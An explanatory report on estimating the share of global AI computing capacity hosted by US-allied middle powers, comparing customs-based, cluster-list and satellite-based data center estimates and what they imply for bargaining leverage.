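# How Much of the World's AI Computing Capacity Sits in US-Allied Middle Powers, and Whether It Gives Them Bargaining Weight

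## What it means for AI capacity to be in a country

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised chips, which companies house by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. About 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware. The remaining 18% or so is spread across other countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the countries of Europe, which work closely with the United States. They are often called middle powers because they have some influence in world politics but cannot match the United States or China alone.

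American companies own or rent much of the hardware in these countries, so the host governments might be able to ask for something in return, such as access to the strongest models. The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, considers it possible that foreign-owned capacity on European soil would already give Europe enough leverage to negotiate that access. Testing this idea requires knowing the *host share*, the percentage of the world's AI computing capacity physically located in a country or group of countries, whoever owns it. The host share depends heavily on what one counts.

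### Inside an AI data center

The core of a data center is its servers, which sit in racks alongside storage and networking equipment. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), also lists a cooling system, batteries and generators for outages, and a connection to the grid. An AI data center differs from an ordinary one in its chips and in how much electricity they draw in a small space. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak electricity demand of 65 households. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they run AI chips, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart.

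Companies use these sites for training and inference. Training builds a model, and for the strongest models it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The chips split the work and constantly exchange results, so developers want them in one place on a fast network. Inference runs a finished model for its users. One request needs only a small part of a site, so a company can spread inference over many smaller data centers. Brookings cites some estimates that inference makes up as much as 80 to 90% of all AI computing. A country without a giant site can therefore still matter to a company that sells AI services, though it matters much less to one looking for a place to train its next model.

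### Measuring capacity in chips

*AI compute* means the processing capacity of specialised AI chips, as distinct from all the computing that goes on in data centers. Counting chips one by one would mislead, because chip types differ widely in speed. Analysts therefore convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI uses this formula:

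H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip) ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero that most AI work cannot use, so Epoch AI halves it. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers the chip multiplies. Epoch AI chose it because it believes the leading laboratories now train at that precision and that it is also common in inference.

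A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), based on the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. About 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). A million chips can therefore equal about 2.3 million H100e or fewer than 700,000, depending on the type of chip.

H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed, but memory and the links between chips also limit performance, above all in inference. In a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A country's share of H100e therefore probably understates its share of useful inference capacity if most of its chips are new, and overstates it if they are older.

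### Measuring capacity in power

Governments and developers more often announce a site's size in megawatts (MW), which can refer to either of two quantities. *IT power* is the electricity capacity available to the servers and the equipment that connects them. *Total facility power* also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of total facility power to IT power at peak load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere. The 99 sites in its 2026 database have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. Comparing one country's IT power with another's facility power can by itself introduce an error of 20 to 50%. Both quantities measure capacity, and average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

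A data center in Øvrebø, in southern Norway, shows how to get from megawatts to H100e. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*, updated in August 2026, puts the site at 42 MW of IT power and infers that it holds Nvidia B200 chips. In Nvidia's rack-scale servers a B200 draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the shared networking, which makes roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip:

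- 42,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.1 gives about 20,000 chips.
- At 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second each, the chips reach about 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
- Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 51,000 H100e, which is Epoch AI's published figure.

The chips alone account for about 24 of the 42 MW. With the default peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need about 59 MW. So one could fairly describe this site as 24, 42 or 59 MW.

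Megawatts therefore don't convert to H100e at a fixed rate, as four of Epoch AI's 2026 entries show. The last column is simple division.

| Site | Stage | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Øvrebø, Norway | Operating | 42 | 51,000 | 1,210 |
| Narvik, Norway | Under construction; projection for end of 2026 | 92 | 265,000 | 2,880 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Operating | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
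| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | Operating | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

The Narvik figures come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. A satellite image from July 2026 showed cooling equipment being installed, and Epoch AI believed that no building was running yet. If the projection holds, each megawatt there will provide more than three times as much compute as a megawatt at New Carlisle, where Amazon installed its own Trainium chips. Because sites built later get better chips, a country's share of the world's megawatts can differ widely from its share of the world's H100e. The estimates for single sites are also rough, and Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

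These differences in size matter a great deal for training. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers do not always disclose such figures, and newer models may have used more. At its theoretical peak, Colossus 2 would complete that many operations in about two days, while the CoreWeave site in Norway would need 58 days. Real runs fall short of peak speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio of roughly 29 to 1 would stay the same. The gap is also widening, as the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

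### Location, ownership and use

The Øvrebø site is in Norway. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, owns the chips, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may be the user but marks this as speculative. At Narvik, also in Norway, the British company Nscale is building a site for Microsoft and Microsoft's customer OpenAI (Perrigo, 2026, *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost*, TIME). The owner of the chips there is probably British and the users are probably American, so the capacity could reasonably be counted as Norwegian, British or American.

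Published datasets each answer only one of these questions. Epoch AI tracks ownership in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) and warns that most of the companies building the strongest models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site of about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) sort machines by location but add that location does not determine who uses them, since customers reach many of them remotely through the cloud. US export rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips outside China in this way, with some restrictions on users and purposes, according to Epoch AI.

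Location, ownership and use each affect a government's bargaining position differently. Location determines which state can inspect a data center or shut it down. Ownership determines who loses money in a shutdown, and which other government may have a claim on the company. The user has to find replacement chips, and so is the party most likely to want a deal quickly. The host share measures only where the capacity is located.

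### Stock and flow

*Stock* is all the capacity installed up to a given date, and *flow* is what arrives in a given period. The two measures give very different results when an industry grows this fast. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old.

Suppose a country hosts 2 million of those 20 million H100e, or 10% of the stock. The next year the world adds 30 million, and the country attracts 5% of them, or 1.5 million. Its capacity has grown by 75%, but its share of the stock has fallen to 7% (3.5 million out of 50 million). If it had attracted 20% of the new chips, its share would have risen to 16%. A country's share of the stock can therefore rise or fall substantially within a year or two, depending on the share of new chips it attracts. For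 a company choosing where to build next, a country's share of new chips is more informative than its share of the stock.

A country's share can also be miscalculated because chips are sold before they are running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if it takes two, about 12 million were. The imaginary country with 2 million H100e running would then have 12.5% or 17% of the world total. Dividing by chips sold would give 10%, but that compares running chips with sold ones. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though the effect is probably small because the total is growing so fast.

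Projects are also at different stages. An *announced* site may exist only in a press release, a site *under construction* has at least broken ground, and an *operating* site has chips running. Adding up capacity across all three stages would treat Narvik, which had no chips running in July 2026, the same as Øvrebø, an operating site.

### Which countries count as allied

The *allied group* consists of Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the member states of the European Union, Norway and Switzerland. Most members belong to NATO or, like Japan and South Korea, have their own defence treaties with the United States. "Allied" is a loose term, though, because Ireland and Austria are in the EU but outside NATO, and Switzerland is neutral. The group includes all EU states because they make much of their market law jointly, and common conditions for data centers would be hard to write if some were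 left out. Norway applies most of the EU's single-market rules, and Switzerland has close treaty ties to that market.

The core group includes the G7 countries other than the United States, the rest of Europe, and South Korea. Australia is the hardest exclusion to defend, because it has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951 and could plausibly join any coalition. It appears only in variants marked as including it.

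There are practical reasons to exclude Taiwan. Most governments in the group do not recognise it as a state, it relies on American arms without a defence treaty, and it matters to AI mainly for making chips rather than hosting them. India cooperates with the United States on security but avoids alliances. Singapore works closely with the American military but is not a treaty ally.

Malaysia, also non-aligned, hosts large sites in the state of Johor, but its capacity is also hard to measure because chips that arrive in Malaysia may not stay there. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. The Gulf states host American forces, but their governments pay for much of their AI construction and negotiate with Washington separately.

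A broader definition of US-allied middle powers makes the group's bargaining position look stronger in two ways. Counting the Gulf states or Malaysia as members would raise the share of AI capacity the group hosts and leave companies fewer places to build outside it.

### What a host government can do to a site

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) therefore expect states that host AI compute to be better able to regulate AI systems than states that do not.

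A host country has the most control over a data center before it is built. The developer needs planning permission and, depending on the place, permits for building, water use and the air pollution from its diesel generators. It also needs a grid connection, which may be harder to get. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and strained grids put about 20% of planned data center projects at risk of delay, according to the IEA's 2025 findings as summarised in NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. A government that can move a project up the queue for a connection can ask for something in return. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024, and found reported setbacks in 12% of them. Political or regulatory trouble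 in the host country was one of the two most common causes, and in the Netherlands environmental rules repeatedly delayed planning.

Once the chips are running, the host country can still inspect the site, withdraw permits or, in the extreme, cut the power. Ordinary permits deal with noise, water and emissions, so enforcing them does not give officials the right to ask which model is running on the servers. To set conditions on the AI itself, the host would generally need a law written for that purpose. The host can shut down the computers much more easily than it can direct their use, because the people who decide what they run may be in another country.

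The owner's home state may also have jurisdiction, because the nationality principle lets a government regulate its companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Norway therefore has jurisdiction over the Øvrebø site through its location, and the United States may have it through CoreWeave. Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome of a dispute between two such states depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

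## Shares estimated from chip shipments and customs records

No government publishes a register of where AI chips are, and the companies that buy them rarely break down their holdings by country. Trade records can help locate the chips because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, where a factory joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Chips used elsewhere must then be exported, and customs offices record the shipments. Epoch AI used such records to build its *AI Chip Imports* database. It released a public explorer of the results on 27 October 2026 and updated the database on 12 November.

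### From Taiwanese exports to national shares

Most chips reach their destination inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts recorded US imports of all semiconductors at $40 billion, or 3% of the world's chip imports, although the United States uses roughly a quarter of all chips. American factories make about 10% of the world's chips, and roughly another 10% enter the country inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other goods. An AI processor might likewise go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and reach Texas inside a finished rack, under the customs code for computers. An estimate based on chip shipments alone would miss that processor's arrival in the United States and attribute to Mexico computing capacity it doesn't have.

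The customs codes also cover much more than AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips, and world imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023. All the AI chips sold that year cost about $32 billion at the unit prices in Epoch AI's sales data. So even if every AI chip crossed a border under that code, about nine-tenths of the imports by value were other products.

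Customs declarations give a shipment's value, but shipments of equal value can differ widely in computing capacity. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits for China, costs about $12,000 and counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents (H100e). Its B200 costs about $37,000 and counts as 2.5 H100e. A billion dollars therefore buys about 12,500 H100e of the H20 or 68,000 H100e of the B200. An analyst has to know which chips were shipped, or guess from the date and destination.

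Customs records miss chips that never cross a border. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, sells its Ascend chips mostly in China, so Epoch AI adds Chinese production separately. It estimates from sales data that Huawei produced 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, equal to about 700,000 H100e. That is roughly 3.5% of the 20 million H100e that all designers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls its error margins for these chips "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue figures to use.

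### The result since 2022

This method puts the United States' share at 72%, China's at about 10% and everyone else's at about 18%. Epoch AI's summary of the result has no separate figure for Britain, Japan or any other member of the allied group.

China's share is 18% by number of chips but less than 10% by compute, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the Epoch AI results. Much of the gap is due to the H20. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s from 2024 to late 2025, and together they provide as much compute as 89,000 B200s.

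The US share of the world's new AI compute has also risen. Banyan Hill puts it at 60 to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), also gives 78% for early 2026 but wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. Epoch AI's summary confirms only the 72% total, so the yearly figures come from second-hand reports.

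If the yearly shares are right, weighting each one by the compute sold in that period should give 72%. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data add up to 6.9 million H100e for 2022 to 2024 and 12.6 million by the middle of 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report citing Epoch AI, says the stock then grew 2.6-fold by the middle of 2026, which makes about 33 million. The table combines these figures, in millions of H100e sold.

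| Period | New compute | US share | To the US | To all others, including China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 6.9 | 60–63% | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 13 | 72% | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 13 | 78% | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Total | 33 | 72% | 23.7 | 9.2 |

The weighted average is 72%, the same as Epoch AI's figure. This supports the values for 2025 and 2026, which carry four-fifths of the weight. The match is weak evidence for the earlier values, because the total would still have been about 70% if the true US share from 2022 to 2024 had been 50%.

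Countries outside the United States are getting more compute every year, even as their share falls. They received about 3.6 million H100e in all of 2025 and 2.9 million in the first six months of 2026.

The totals in the table are estimates that Epoch AI keeps revising. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world stock of just over 15 million H100e. The current figure for the end of 2025 is higher, at about 20 million, partly because the January estimate covered Nvidia's sales only up to late October. Dividing a country's chips by the older number would overstate its share by about a third.

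The number of Amazon's chips is also uncertain. You et al. infer it mainly from two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, which held an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips as of January 2026. They assume this was perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips deployed. If the share were 70%, the world total for the end of 2025 would be about 2% lower, a small change next to the other uncertainties here.

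### What the remaining 18% contains

The 18% is about 6 million of the 33 million H100e. It covers the allied group as well as Malaysia, Singapore, India, the Gulf states, Taiwan, Brazil, Australia and everyone else. The allied share is therefore below 18%, by about three percentage points for every million H100e in the other countries.

Malaysia alone could account for a significant share of the world's new AI compute. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If spent entirely on B200 chips, that would have bought the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s, or around a seventh of the world's new AI compute that month. The true amount was lower, because "computer systems" covers more than AI servers and a server contains more than its AI chips. Even a third of it would be a lot for a country of Malaysia's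 size. In July 2025, the Taipei Times reported that Oracle and other American companies were greatly expanding their data centers there.

Megaspeed, reportedly the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, imported $4.6 billion of it from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. If all of that money had gone to chips, it would have bought 180,000 to 310,000 H100e at Epoch AI's chip prices, or 3 to 5% of the AI computing capacity outside the United States and China.

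The non-allied part of the 18% may grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists almost 24 GW of announced projects of a gigawatt or more outside the United States, China and Europe. South Korea and Canada account for 7.6 GW, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil for the other 16 GW. Developers often drop or shrink announced projects, and *Compute Forecast* predicts more trouble for the largest of these than for projects in the United States or Europe. But if the non-allied projects go ahead at the same rate as the allied ones, the 18% upper bound will exceed the allied share by more than it does now.

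### How quickly the shares can move

A stock that grew 2.6-fold in a year consists of 62% chips less than a year old and 38% older ones. A country's share of the stock one year on, if growth continues at that rate, is:

share after one year = (share now + 1.6 × share of the year's new chips) ÷ 2.6

With 72% of the stock and 78% of new chips, the United States would hold about 76% of the stock by the middle of 2027. If China stayed at 10%, the share left for all other countries, which is the most that allied countries could hold, would fall from 18% to 14%, even if no site in an allied country closed.

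Epoch AI's estimates of the growth rate differ. It fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. A newer estimate, from October 2026, gives 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Much of the difference arises because the newer estimate leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and as Nvidia's H100 reached buyers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

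Even at 2.5-fold growth, one year's shipments come to about one and a half times everything delivered before, so the choice between the two rates matters less than it might seem. Shipments also vary sharply from quarter to quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That is a third of what all countries other than the United States and China had received in four and a half years. Where Google puts those chips could shift national shares by several percentage points.

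Recent deliveries matter even more for inference. Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200, the B300 and the racks built from them) first sold in late 2024. By mid-2026 they made up 50% of the world's peak 8-bit compute but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The 73% comes from Epoch AI's model of chip performance. When Epoch AI checked the model on real hardware, one Blackwell system reached about half its predicted speed.

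### Re-exports and third-country assembly

Chips often cross several borders before they are used, and each crossing can add them to another country's import total. If Taiwan ships processors to a factory in Mexico and the factory ships finished servers to Texas, both Mexico and the United States have imported the chips. To avoid counting the chips twice, the analyst has to subtract Mexico's exports from its imports, which works only if the import and export records use comparable codes and values. The values are hard to match because a server's price also includes memory, networking parts and the factory's margin. Trading hubs that import equipment mainly to resell it raise the same problem.

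The estimate could also understate the allied share. American companies assemble some servers for customers in Europe or Asia. If chips that entered the United States and left again inside these servers were still counted in the American total, the allied share would be too low, and 18% would no longer be a strict ceiling. Epoch AI describes its shares as where the compute has "ended up", which suggests that it tries to remove such flows. Uncorrected re-exports of about 330,000 H100e would move one percentage point from the United States to other countries, so only a large error would change the picture.

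### Smuggling and the Chinese share

Smuggled chips are the hardest to place because they run in a different country from the one listed in their paperwork. The clearest example is the server trade between Malaysia and China, where China recorded $3.2 billion more in imports than Malaysia recorded in exports. An estimate based on Malaysia's export records would count the unmatched servers in Malaysia, while one based on China's import records would count them in China.

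At Epoch AI's chip prices, $3.2 billion buys at most 130,000 to 220,000 H100e, which is well under 1% of the world total. That many chips could still considerably change the share of a single country such as Malaysia.

Some of the gap may come from recordkeeping rather than diversion. Countries differ in how they record goods that only pass through a port, and an exporter and an importer can name different countries of origin for the same server. Malaysia said in March 2025 that its investigation had found no evidence of the suspected shipments of advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Taipei Times, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. C4ADS found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and considers its count too low because it includes only chips the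 documents name.

The Malaysian route is also only part of the total. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world stock at that date. At the upper end, smuggling would have supplied most of China's compute.

The 18% is too high if the customs estimate counts these smuggled chips there instead of in China's share. Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100e would be roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the world stock at the end of 2025. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had only about 7%, so the 10% in *AI Chip Imports* probably includes most of them already. If it doesn't, about two points of the remaining 18% belong to China at the median smuggling estimate, and almost five at the upper end, before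 counting any smuggling in 2026.

The allied share would hardly change in either case. The suspected routes run mostly through Malaysia and Singapore, which are outside the group, so counting those chips in China would shrink the non-allied part of the 18% and bring that ceiling closer to the allied share.

Other counts of Chinese compute broadly agree with the 10%, though they measure different things. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100e, of which about 1 million is rented from clouds abroad. The 3.6 million inside the country would be 11% of the world's stock in the middle of 2026, or a little less if the estimate refers to a later month. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates 2.8 million H100e,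 including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It reached that figure in two independent ways, by adding up the supply of chips and by working back from the compute that Chinese models require. ChinaTalk says it is confident only of the order of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts chips by the owner's home country instead of by location. Europe 2031 puts China's share by ownership at around 11%, measured in gigawatts. Chinese-designed chips need more power for the same compute, so China's share will generally be higher in gigawatts than in H100e.

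Site-based databases start from buildings and known machines, so they don't need customs records. The count in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15% in 2025, leaving 10% for all other countries.

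## Shares estimated by counting clusters and data centers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, April 2025) estimates shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China from a list of individual *clusters*, large groups of AI chips on a single campus. A cluster qualified if, on the day it started running, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's fastest cluster. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100e.

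### Finding the clusters

The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and ran separate searches for each country and year. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to extract the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the candidates by hand. They added entries from the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners join voluntarily. Two Chinese-speaking analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong.

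The team analysed 470 of the 825 entries in the resulting file. They left out 113 clusters that were only planned, 99 that were too small or did not fit the definition, 92 possible duplicates, and 51 that were too uncertain or might be spread over several sites.

As of March 2025, the remaining clusters totaled 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Britain, Germany and Japan ranked high when governments and universities owned the fastest machines. But companies' share of the listed performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the companies that bought the most chips were mainly American.

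China's 15% is its share of speed at 16-bit precision, a measure by which it has 21% as much compute as the United States. In H100e, which Pilz and colleagues calculate from 8-bit speed where they can, China has 13% as much, and its share of the list falls to roughly 10%. Missing data may explain part of the difference, because Chinese announcements often leave out the chip type, and a cluster with no known 8-bit speed counts for less in H100e.

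### How much the cluster list misses

Pilz and colleagues estimated that their list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute in early 2025, based on public reports of chip production and purchases. The list includes 830,000 of the 2.5 to 4.5 million H100 and H200 chips made by then, but only 95,000 of Google's 4 million or more TPUs. It has 149,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s and none of Apple's 180,000. Companies like to announce their largest machines but gain little from publishing the rest.

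The list has so few clusters that a single one can shift the national shares. Colossus, the xAI site in Memphis, supplied about 16% of the listed performance. Without it, the US share would drop from 75% to 70% and the EU's would rise from 4.6% to 5.5%.

If coverage were equal everywhere, the EU would have had 250,000 to 500,000 H100e in March 2025, five to ten times what the list shows. Pilz and colleagues believe the shares are broadly right despite the low coverage, but they could test this only for China. The market research firm IDC has estimated China's total 16-bit performance, and the list contained 10 to 20% of that total in each year from 2020 to 2024. Pilz and colleagues found no reliable total for any other country.

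Coverage of the allied group is therefore unverified, and at least two biases distort the estimates in opposite directions. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, which raises the estimated share of countries where public supercomputers make up much of the total. The search was also more likely to miss clusters described only in languages other than English or Chinese, which lowers the estimated shares of Japan, South Korea and much of continental Europe.

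Customs data suggest that the list misses more compute outside the United States than inside it. Second-hand reports of the customs data give the United States only 60 to 63% of the compute added from 2022 to 2024, while the list, which dates from about the same time, gives it 75%. The customs figure of 72% is closer to the list's, but it includes chips delivered well into 2026. One likely reason for the gap is the list's size threshold, which excludes chips in small installations that customs records count.

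Epoch AI now maintains the list under the name GPU clusters. Its headline shares date from May 2025 and match those of Pilz and colleagues. A later report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, still uses the May 2025 figure for the United States. The world's stock of AI compute has grown almost fivefold since the end of 2024, so that figure covers a minority of the hardware now in use.

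### Planned clusters counted as existing ones

Epoch AI's database also lists unbuilt clusters, marked "Planned" in a status column. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely copied ranking by the data center operator TRG Datacenters, appears to have added them to the existing ones. It puts South Korea fourth with 5.1 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. The table compares the ranking's totals with the largest planned entries in Epoch AI's database, in millions of H100e.

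| Country | Total in the ranking | Planned entries in the database | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 | 2029–2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 | 2028–2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2027 |

South Korea's total comes almost entirely from one proposed 3 GW project. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for that project a very rough estimate, based on the stated power and the completion year. For systems several years away, it assumes that chips will keep getting more efficient at the historical rate (*GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025). The 5.1 million H100e are therefore a forecast for a data center and chips that did not exist in 2025.

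The Emirati total also counts one gigawatt of capacity twice. Epoch AI creates a new entry whenever a cluster grows substantially, and links it to the old one. The entry of 20 million H100e covers an entire 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and the entry of 2.5 million covers a 1 GW part of the same campus.

The American figure of 39.7 million H100e is also inflated, because about half of it almost certainly comes from a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100e, which Epoch AI marks as "Unlikely".

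The ten countries in the ranking total 79 million H100e, four times as much as chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China's total is only 400,000, a thirteenth of South Korea's, because none of the largest planned projects in the database is Chinese.

A different selection from the same database gives a much more plausible result. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, published on an anonymous website, uses 482 clusters with confirmed locations and performance, and puts the US share at 77.6% and China's at 10.8%. Epoch AI advises against using the raw file and offers a processed version that excludes low-certainty rumours and possible duplicates.

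### From satellite images to megawatts

Epoch AI's second site-based source, the AI Data Centers database, starts from buildings instead of announcements about chips. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, it covered 99.

Researchers find sites through company statements, news reports or satellite images of neighbouring sites. From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse, so they check for cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. To count cooling fans, Epoch AI buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

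Permits can provide information that the images cannot, such as plans for buildings not yet started. Applications for air-quality permits list the number and size of a site's planned backup generators. Companies often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their combined capacity gives a rough estimate of its peak power. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI sites, because more of them now have backup for only part of their load.

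The cooling equipment provides a separate estimate. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how much power its servers can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The next step is:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

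The overhead is needed because power supplies and lighting also produce heat.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the first step works. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling (about 4.4 kilowatts), that flow corresponds to 212 MW.

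Epoch AI has been able to check the model directly against the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. Elsewhere it compared the model with indirect evidence, such as a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. These comparisons are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts.

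The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. The model once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

To convert megawatts into H100e, Epoch AI infers the chip type at most sites from the owner and the opening date. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s. A wrong guess can make the H100e figure wrong by a large factor.

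### Mostly American coverage

Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Both the compute at the listed sites and the world total are uncertain estimates.

The coverage has risen quickly, mainly because researchers have added sites. It was about 27% in July 2026, with more than 60 sites, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. By September it was 44%, with 86 sites. Liang also says the 27% equals 12 million H100e at sites operating or under construction, which would imply a world total of 44 million, a third more than chip designers had sold by mid-2026. The 12 million therefore probably includes capacity that was not yet running, a milder version of the mistake in TRG's ranking.

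Most of the sites are in the United States, and only three of the 86 in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of the database, attributes the low Chinese number to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building.

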